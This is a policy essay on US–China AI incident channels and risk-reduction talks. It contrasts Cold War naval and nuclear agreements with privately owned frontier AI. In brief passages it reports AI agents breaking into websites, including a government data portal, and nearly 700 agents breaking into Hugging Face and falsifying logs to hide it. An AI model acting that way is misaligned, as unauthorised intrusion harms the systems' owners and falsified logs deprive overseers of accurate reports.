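# Private AI developers and US–China risk-reduction agreements: what changes when the state does not own the technology

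## What the Cold War agreements relied on, and where US–China talks stand

Risk-reduction agreements are meant to prevent accidents, misreadings and escalation between rivals without limiting what either side may own. The United States and the Soviet Union made several during the Cold War. They opened a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, set rules for warships that met at sea in 1972, and promised in 1988 to announce long-range missile launches in advance. The United States and China are now attempting something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to set up an incident channel through which the two governments would tell each other about AI incidents.

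The Cold War agreements dealt with weapons that governments owned, guarded and commanded, whoever made the parts. Frontier models belong to companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, which train them, compete over them, and sell them or give them away in civilian markets. From here on, "developers" means companies that train frontier models. A president can order the navy to carry out a promise about a warship, but will usually need a developer to act to keep a promise about a model. How much that matters depends on what the older agreements required of the people who carried them out.

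### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, from signature to practice

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and captains on both sides used their hulls to push the other side's ships out of the way. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. On 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow, US Secretary of the Navy John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander-in-chief of the Soviet Navy, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas.

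The agreement set a code of conduct for encounters between the two navies but did not cap their forces. Ships had to keep well clear of each other and avoid manoeuvres that hindered the other side's formations. A ship on surveillance had to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Captains could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights on its bridge, and pilots could not fly mock attacks or aerobatics over it. Each side also had to broadcast a warning three to five days before any activity on the high seas that endangered ships or aircraft.

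These rules were easy to pass on to the people who steered the ships. Article II required each party to "take measures to instruct the commanding officers" of its ships, which meant giving them an order. Gorshkov commanded the Soviet fleets and could issue it himself. On the American side, the Chief of Naval Operations put the rules in a standing instruction, which went down through the fleets to the captains, who faced naval discipline if they ignored it. The Nixon administration concluded the agreement on the president's own authority, without a vote in the Senate. Congress did not have to pass an implementing law (a domestic law or rule that turns a government's international promise into a duty on companies and persons), because there were no companies or private persons to put under a duty.

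The two navies also reported incidents to each other. When ships collided or an encounter caused damage, the US Navy gave its account to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy gave its own to the American attaché in Moscow. Officers from the two navies met once a year, alternating between the two capitals, to review the incidents. They kept the meetings quiet and professional. The meetings had a practical use because a delegation that conceded a point could go home and have the captain corrected. In 1985 a dispute over a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the meeting, but the annual meetings continued.

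The agreement also had limits. It covered only the high seas, and in February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* inside Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. Even here, the Soviet captains were acting on orders from their chain of command, so Washington knew whom to complain to.

The arrangement was workable largely because Article I limits "ship" to the two parties' warships and naval auxiliaries, and defines a warship as one commanded by an officer whom the government has commissioned. Every ship it covered therefore belonged to one of two governments, each of which already had a chain of command that reached every captain. Each navy also had only some hundreds of large vessels, which the other could see, identify and count. Private buyers did not acquire destroyers from the US Navy, alter them and operate them for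 their own purposes. Some AI developers allow something close to that when they release a model with open weights, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

A later protocol, of May 1973, extended protection to non-military ships. The two governments agreed that their warships and military aircraft would not stage mock attacks on each other's non-military ships, which still meant giving orders to their own sailors and pilots. But each government promised only to notify merchant ships of the agreement's safety provisions, whereas it had a duty to instruct its own forces. This suggests that governments promise less when they do not own the ships.

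### What the government owned, and what the contractors did

American companies did a large part of the work of building the country's nuclear weapons, so the contrast with AI is less sharp than it would be if the state had built them alone. Du Pont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar above its costs. In the 1950s it built and ran the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. Union Carbide ran uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from the war until 1984.

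The companies did not own what they made. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it, except those too small to make enough for a bomb. Du Pont and Union Carbide worked for the government under contract, supplying engineers, managers and industrial expertise. They could not sell plutonium to another customer, publish the process to build a reputation, or decide that a product was ready for release.

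In 1954 Congress loosened the government's monopoly with a new Atomic Energy Act, which let private companies build and own power reactors under licence, although the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. From then on nuclear energy was a dual-use technology, meaning it had both civilian and military uses, and private industry took part in the civilian uses while weapons stayed under government control. The Soviet Union had no such division between public and private. A state directorate created in August 1945, which became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building in 1953, ran the reactors, the enrichment plants and the weapons works.

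Private contractors made much of the American arsenal, but AI differs in who owns and commands the technology. An American AI developer owns its model, decides when to release it and chooses its customers, which may include the government. But the government's nuclear monopoly was also created by law, through the 1946 Act. That step was far easier than it would be today because the government had paid for the nuclear industry and already controlled it, so there were no private owners to buy out and no market to close.

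### How Kissinger, Allison and Sullivan put the contrast

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2023) named private development as the first of three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They observed that governments had led the development of nuclear technology, whereas entrepreneurs and companies were driving AI, with scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms far ahead of any comparable government effort. They concluded that companies in a fierce struggle with one another weigh risks against rewards for themselves and are certain to give national interests too little weight.

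"Certain" is stronger than Kissinger and Allison's argument supports. In the same essay they credit the leading American companies with accepting responsibilities beyond those to shareholders, and point to the joint safety pledge that seven of them made at the White House in July 2023. But they still wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. They also wanted the American and Chinese presidents to tell each other what each was doing to keep domestic companies from exporting risks. In the nuclear talks each superpower had described how it guarded its own arsenal against theft and unauthorised use, whereas under this proposal each president would have to describe how he supervises technology his government does not own.

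The owners of AI technology also change. Kissinger and Allison named Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as the Chinese companies to watch, and their list did not include DeepSeek or Z.ai. By contrast, the same two governments owned the superpower arsenals from 1949 until the Soviet Union broke up.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, gives private development less prominence than Kissinger and Allison do. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) lists it fourth of five reasons why AI needs more inventive approaches than arms control. He writes that the private sector drives AI development "at least in the US", through many competing companies, and leaves open whether the same holds in China. His conclusion, that a wider range of actors has to take part in discussions about reducing the risks, is also more modest than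 theirs. He does not specify whether these actors should take part as advisers or as parties with duties of their own.

The other items on the two lists suggest that private ownership explains only part of the difficulty. Both lists include verification, since inspectors can count warheads but not algorithms. Kissinger and Allison add the speed at which AI advances, which they think rules out long negotiations. Sullivan adds that a single model can serve research, commerce and attack; that terrorists, and AI systems pursuing aims their makers never intended, can threaten both countries at once; and that experts disagree widely about how far and how fast the technology will advance. If Washington and Beijing took over every developer, each government could give orders to the people who train the models, as Gorshkov could to his captains, but it would still struggle to count the other side's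 models or determine what they could do.

### The talks from November 2024 to September 2026

The first AI commitment between the two countries did not involve private industry. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan, who was in office at the time, recalls that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American risk-reduction proposals on principle, and agreeing would separate Beijing from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. A meeting of the two governments' experts in Geneva earlier that year had ended without significant results. But the statement concerned state-owned weapons, so each president could keep the commitment by instructing his own forces.

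Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Their summit chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, government bodies for managing commerce between the two countries, and AI next came up in the trade talks. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry announced that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of those talks, in New York (state broadcaster 央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Bessent had already told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

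The leaders' own commitments came out of Xi's state visit to Washington that week and appear in separate US and Chinese texts. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to occur by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), gives substantially the same terms, with a dialogue, a next round in November, and a channel for incidents.

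The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's official term for AI, but Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout. In technical usage, superintelligence means a system that surpasses people in every intellectual field, so someone reading the American text literally could conclude that the channel covers only such systems. Nobody appears to intend that, but a binding agreement would need to rule it out.

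A larger gap is the lack of an agreed definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what kinds of notification each side would owe the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the theft of a model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the line. The navies had settled both matters in the 1972 text, which named collisions and damage as events to report to the naval attachés.

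The same report says OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued that if something similar happened to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A Soviet admiral could ask his captain what had happened, but in LaRoche's case a company would have the facts first, and its government would have nothing to send through the channel until the company reported them.

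### Shenzhen, and what followed

Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Private developers own those models, so this part of the talks concerns technology that the state does not own. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable, according to 經濟通's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026). Neither man promised a treaty, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for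 the foreseeable future.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one new joint decision, to map out an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Its only sentence on AI reports Xi telling Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua's English text attributes this statement to Xi alone, and Trump's reported remarks do not mention AI. Some coverage described a mutual pledge instead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, for instance, says that both sides promised greater cooperation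 on AI, according to the Chinese readout.

When that article appeared, the American government had not published its own account of the summit. Bessent later gave one orally, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what makes an operation "major", how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

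The evidence for this understanding is thin, but the understanding resembles the 1972 agreement more closely than anything else in the talks does. It concerns armed forces, so if it is real, each president can carry it out by order, even where a company supplied the software. Du Pont's role at Savannah River similarly gave the company no say over the use of warheads.

Trump's own announcement went further but gave less detail. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", a notable shift from his insistence that regulation would hold back American innovation. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. When NBC asked what minimal safeguards would involve, Trump said he and Xi had not gone into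 definitions, according to a Reuters account in Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two leaders did adopt a written four-point declaration with Vladimir Putin on 19 November, covering strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. On AI, the September texts remain the only published commitments between Trump and Xi that both governments have described in matching terms.

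While the presidents were in Shenzhen, their armed forces were meeting in Shanghai, much as the US and Soviet navies did under their 1972 agreement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that from 18 to 20 November, Chinese and American officers reviewed a year's observance of the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and agreed on topics for 2027. They met under a 1998 maritime consultation agreement, which has been less durable than its Soviet predecessor. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. A government can still withdraw from talks even when a single owner and a clear chain of command make its promises easy to carry out.

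It is uncertain whether the AI dialogue held its November round. The September texts allowed the summit to count as the next exchange, and The Korea Times read the American text that way, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit mentions no session of the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate meeting for 27 November, with preparations running through the trade talks. It named no source for the date, and no public report confirms that the meeting took place. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

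## Work out whose action each promise depends on

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the 2026 incident channel are both commitments between governments, but only the incident channel could fail because a company stayed silent. The drafter's first task is therefore to list, for each proposed promise, everyone who must act or refrain from acting for it to work.

### Six promises and the people who would have to keep them

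The United States and China have already agreed, at least in outline, to keep nuclear launch under human control and to give notice of incidents. Bessent has put pre-release model testing on the agenda. Sullivan warns that terrorists could use AI to paralyse critical infrastructure or make new biological weapons, so both governments have a reason to keep dangerous models from them.

A ban on AI-enabled attacks on each side's military command networks would build on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. Limits on training, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model, would be arms control rather than risk reduction. The table includes them to show how much more help a government would need from companies to keep a cap than to keep a rule about its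 own conduct.

A group has the means to keep a promise if it can do what the promise requires or prevent what it forbids. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and chip companies design or make the processors. "Users" includes criminals and terrorists as well as ordinary customers.

| Promise | Armed forces and intelligence services | Developers | Cloud and chip companies | Publishers of open weights | Users |
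|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Hold nearly all the means | May supply software | No direct part | No direct part | None |
| No AI-enabled attack on command networks | Hold most of the means: they can order their own hackers to stay out | Keep their own AI agents contained and refuse requests for attacks | Can cut off an attacker who rents their machines | Cannot stop an attacker who has already downloaded a model | Private hackers could attack without orders |
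| Notice of incidents | Know only about their own systems | Hold the logs and usually learn the facts first | May see unusual activity on their machines | Lose sight of a model after publishing it | Victims may see the damage first |
| Testing before release | Can lend secret expertise on weapons | Hold the model and set the release date | Supply machines for the tests | Must test before publishing, since they cannot recall a model | None before release |
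| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Guard their own copies and can help companies to stop thieves | Guard the weights and screen customers | Can screen buyers and renters | Can put a model within everyone's reach | Can pass copies on or remove safeguards |
| Limits on training | Can limit only their own projects | Decide how large each training run is | Can detect or refuse large runs | Give others a model to build on | Can train a published model further |

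Nuclear launch is the simplest case. A developer may have written software that helps an officer interpret a warning, but the developer has no say in the decision to fire. Its role still matters a little. Sullivan worries that armed forces are leaving less time for decisions as they adopt AI, and a commander with a few minutes and a single machine-written assessment may be in control only in name. But the government, as the customer, can decide what to buy and can forbid its officers to rely on the software.

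If each government promises that its own forces will not use AI to attack the other's command networks, it can carry out most of the promise by order. A broader promise that no such attack will come from its territory would give more protection, but a government could not reliably keep it, because it would also answer for criminals and for companies whose AI agents get out of control. OpenAI has already acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, so an intrusion can start without an order from any government.

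These two promises, like most of the Cold War agreements, largely concern a state's own conduct. So does the understanding on military operations that Bessent described in November 2026. The AI case therefore differs from the nuclear one only from the third row of the table onward, where the armed forces no longer hold most of the means.

Notice of incidents depends on developers because they keep the records of what their models did. A cloud company may see that a customer's machines are behaving oddly without knowing why, and a victim may see the damage without knowing that AI caused it. Even incomplete reporting would have some value. If four out of five developers reported serious incidents to their governments, the channel would carry more information than it does now.

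Testing before release also depends on developers, and a company can promise it without its government. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the corporate pledges at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, although China did not join the intergovernmental statement there. The signatories promised, among other things, to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them.

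The same researchers compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. This suggests that American and Chinese testers could agree on some risks to test for. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the American side of the comparison relied on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked.

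Keeping dangerous models from terrorists is harder because one developer's failure can defeat the precautions of all the others. A developer can screen its customers and guard its weights, but if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model, terrorists can download that one instead. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, which leaves some time to prepare before a dangerous capability is openly available.

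Limits on training would involve the most companies. The developer decides how large a training run should be, but it often rents the machines, which contain chips that other firms designed and manufactured. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. If the two governments enforced a limit through the supply of chips, it would depend partly on a manufacturer based in neither the United States nor mainland China.

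### Who owns the computers and the models

Developers and cloud companies appear so often in the table because companies own most of the technology. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which are large installations of specialised chips that can train big models. In this dataset, companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Mixed projects made up the rest.

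This is a recent change. As late as June 2023, the most powerful system on the researchers' list was Frontier, which belongs to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built with 200,000 chips at an estimated cost of $7 billion. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each.

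The exact percentages are uncertain because the data covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They probably understate the companies' share, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The figures also reflect the United States more than China, because in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance in the data and China about 15%. Pilz and colleagues count a system as private if a company owns it, which appears to include companies owned by the Chinese state.

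Newer estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, cover chips rather than whole supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It has a separate category for China, but defines it as chips sold to companies based there and warns against treating it as a measure of government ownership.

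OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Renting could help a government that had promised to limit training, because both the developer and the cloud company would know about a large run and either could report it. But Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, so rules for cloud companies would affect many customers who have nothing to do with frontier models.

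Companies dominate model development even more than machine ownership. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. By country, 50 came from the United States and 30 from China. OpenAI released the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The count relies on a hand-picked list of models that researchers know about, so it would miss any model an army had trained in secret. A secret military model at the frontier would still need a very large number of chips, most of which companies own.

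US spending figures also show far more private than federal money going into AI. Federal agencies put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, while private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. These figures cover different periods and different kinds of money, but those differences can't explain so wide a gap. Spending on data centres and chips is larger still. In 2025 Microsoft announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure, and Amazon's cloud division more than $100 billion. Epoch AI now estimates the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

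But the US government is becoming a much bigger customer. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) find in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* that federal AI spending is rising sharply and goes mostly to defence. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the Defense Department accounts for 1,319 of 1,743 federal AI contracts, with a potential value of $90.7 billion. That figure is the most the contracts could pay out, not a budget. A large customer can set terms for the systems it buys, which helps with promises about military conduct, but it gains less influence over what the supplier sells to everyone else.

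Chinese companies spend less than their American rivals, but their spending is also growing fast. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* puts capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 at 67.7 billion yuan for Alibaba, 52.8 billion for Tencent and 11.4 billion for Baidu, or roughly $20 billion in total. It also cites the credit-rating agency Moody's as saying that ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion in 2026. Alibaba spent more than half as much in the June quarter as in its whole financial year to March, for which BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) gives a figure of 126 billion yuan. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

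Government and company spending are harder to compare in China because the two are mixed. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) cites an estimate by researchers at Renmin University that Chinese companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. But that figure includes the three big state-owned telecoms operators, and the article lists government budgets, lending by state-dominated banks and state-backed venture funds as further sources of finance. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* notes that state investors can also pay for data centres and power grids that take years to earn a return. DigiChina's *Forum* on China's current five-year plan suggests that the central government is also reasserting its authority over where companies build computing capacity. Alibaba and DeepSeek are still companies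 with customers and competitors, but being private implies less independence from the state in China than in the United States.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology

AI is both privately owned and dual-use, and it is easy to blame one trait for problems that the other causes. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer a way to separate them. They observe that nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, including ships, rockets and reactors that states have managed to limit by treaty. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why some negotiations fail. They argue that the outcome depends partly on two properties that vary by technology.

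Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert a civilian version for military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, which a cargo ship cannot quickly acquire. When the versions look alike, a government needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

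The other property is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when a technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. Integration determines how much harm an inspection can do. An inspector who visits an isolated nuclear plant learns about nuclear work and little else. An inspector checking a limit on armed drones at a drone factory may also learn about the country's other military drones, its wartime production capacity and its companies' commercial secrets.

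The worst case for Vaynman and Volpe combines low distinguishability with high integration, because then the cure for one problem aggravates the other. The parties cannot detect cheating without close inspection, and close inspection exposes too much. The authors call this combination the "dead zone". They examined 24 weapons technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those that fell into it. Their examples fill the four positions like this:

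| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to checking limits | Production of uranium and plutonium: states accepted close inspection |
| **Many uses** | Warships: states relied on their own intelligence services | Anti-satellite weapons, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The 1980s talks on anti-satellite weapons show how verifying an agreement can require inspections that a government considers too risky. Many spacecraft built for other purposes could also disable a satellite, so the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban. Inspections might in principle have solved that problem, but they would have exposed American military and civilian space systems to Soviet inspectors, a risk the administration considered unacceptable.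 The two governments never agreed on a ban, although they accepted detailed inspections of missiles in 1987 and 1991.

Nuclear weapons appear in two places in the scheme. The missiles that carry them are easy to recognise and have few other uses. The plants that make their explosive material are hard to tell from civilian ones, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe disagree here with Sullivan, who sees a fairly straightforward line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons. American intelligence analysts also found the line hard to draw in 1963, when they described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

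The line became easier to enforce after states let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency into their plants. States could accept these inspections because nuclear technology was so isolated. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear industry, but raised no concern about military secrets outside it.

Frontier AI fits the dead zone well. The same model, perhaps running on the same chips, can write software for a bank or look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, depending on what the user types. An inspector who examined a model closely enough to rule out military use could learn how the developer had built it, which would be valuable to competitors and intelligence services. Vaynman and Volpe expect both problems to persist and conclude that attempts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". That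 conclusion is stronger than their evidence allows, because they tested their theory on weapons and weapon platforms and their judgement on AI is a forecast from it. They also say that technology does not determine the outcome of negotiations.

Their forecast also covers arms control, and they suggest that governments might do better to manage how each side behaves than to limit what it can build. In the table of promises, this favours the rules on nuclear launch and command networks over limits on training. The drawback, they say, is that a government can respond only after the damage is done. This is a serious problem for a rule on nuclear launch, because the other side might discover a breach only when missiles were in the air. The rule's strength is that neither government wants to let a machine make the launch decision.

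### What private ownership adds to dual use

Vaynman and Volpe say little about who owns a technology. One way to test whether ownership matters is to look for cases where dual use and private ownership don't occur together. The anti-satellite talks, for example, failed even though governments ran most of the space systems at stake, so dual use can block an agreement without private ownership adding to the problem.

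The chemical industry was closer to AI in ownership, because private companies owned much of it. Chemicals had widespread civilian uses, while chemical weapons had a narrow military role. States still concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Private ownership did not prevent the agreement, but it gave negotiators another group to satisfy. Two cases are too few to establish how private ownership affects agreements, particularly because the technologies also differed in other ways.

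Suppose an AI agent with no military use accidentally breaks into a foreign bank. Nobody needs to distinguish a weapon from a civilian product, and no inspector threatens to expose military secrets. The government still cannot notify the other country unless the developer tells it what happened, a difficulty that comes entirely from private ownership.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory leaves this difficulty out because it treats a state as a single actor that knows what it has, weighs what to reveal, and can carry out what it signs. With AI, a government may not even be sure what it has. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data on the computing infrastructure in their own countries. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models or how long they trained them. A company may also object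 to revealing information that its government would gladly share with the other side, because the company would bear the commercial loss.

State ownership would therefore help with some promises far more than others. It would make little difference to promises about nuclear launch, because the armed forces already control the weapons. It would make promises to report incidents and test models before release much easier to keep, because officials could order the engineers to do both. It would help less with limits on training, because each government would still have to verify that the other was complying.

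Private development also has one advantage for the two governments, because companies that want customers release many models that the other government can test. Of the 95 notable models in the Stanford count, developers offered 45 through an interface that outside programmers can use, and many others as open weights. An American official can have someone download and test a Chinese open model, whereas Soviet engineers could not buy American missiles to test. This testing requires no inspectors or treaty, but it does not cover unreleased models, which are the ones that matter for testing before release and for limits on training.

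## Decide who negotiates and what a government can promise for its companies

Developers hold most of the means to report incidents and to test models before release, which is an obvious reason to invite them to the talks. Washington and Beijing have so far left them out. The two governments could instead bring company experts along, leave some issues to unofficial talks, or encourage companies in both countries to make their own pledges. Their choice also affects the wording of any agreement, because officials who negotiate without their companies may promise things that the companies cannot or will not do.

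### Officials alone, in Geneva and New York

The first US–China government talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion therefore drifted into politics and trade. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that Beijing's use of diplomats instead of engineers and scientists greatly limited the substance of the talks.

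The official records don't entirely fit this account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists China's science ministry, industry ministry, internet regulator and planning agency alongside its foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, lists the same bodies and adds that Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the delegation. The two Americans who chaired the meeting with him, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, were also policy officials, and neither government listed a company.

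The lists give few names, so China may still have sent less technical people from those ministries. But the two sides had also come to talk about different things. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Sending more engineers would not have settled either complaint. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that nobody can fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship.

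The talks of September 2026 had even less technical leadership. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which provided the rooms but did not take part. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He has kept the lead since then, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the main American official responsible for relations with China.

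R Street objects to the Treasury setting technical norms for AI, and fears that finance officials will want a summit to produce binding commitments and measurable targets. That concern is reasonable for testing standards, which a trade negotiator could easily get wrong. It matters less for the incident channel, at least at this stage, because technical staff will have nothing to pass on until someone senior gets several ministries to cooperate, and Bessent and He have the seniority to do that.

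### What developers would bring, and what speaks against them

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, wants people with experience inside AI laboratories at the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his view that a senior political figure helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". A recent incident supports him. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Diplomats negotiating a notice rule would need someone to tell them how quickly a developer can detect such a break-in and how sure it can be of the cause. Developers can also act on what they find by shutting down an agent or cutting off a customer.

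Since 1974, American trade law has let such people serve as industry advisers. They hold security clearances and read and comment on draft texts, but do not negotiate. Chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in a similar way. The AI talks run through trade officials, so Greer's office would know how to set this up.

One reason to keep companies in an advisory role is their commercial interest. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that American industry figures are trying to persuade China to stop publishing its most powerful models for anyone to use. They have a real security argument, since hackers could download a model that breaks into networks quickly. But American developers that sell access to closed models would also gain customers if the free Chinese ones disappeared. An official listening to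 them would find it hard to tell whether security or profit was behind their advice. MacCarthy and Schonander think the American side should not press China on open models in these talks, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

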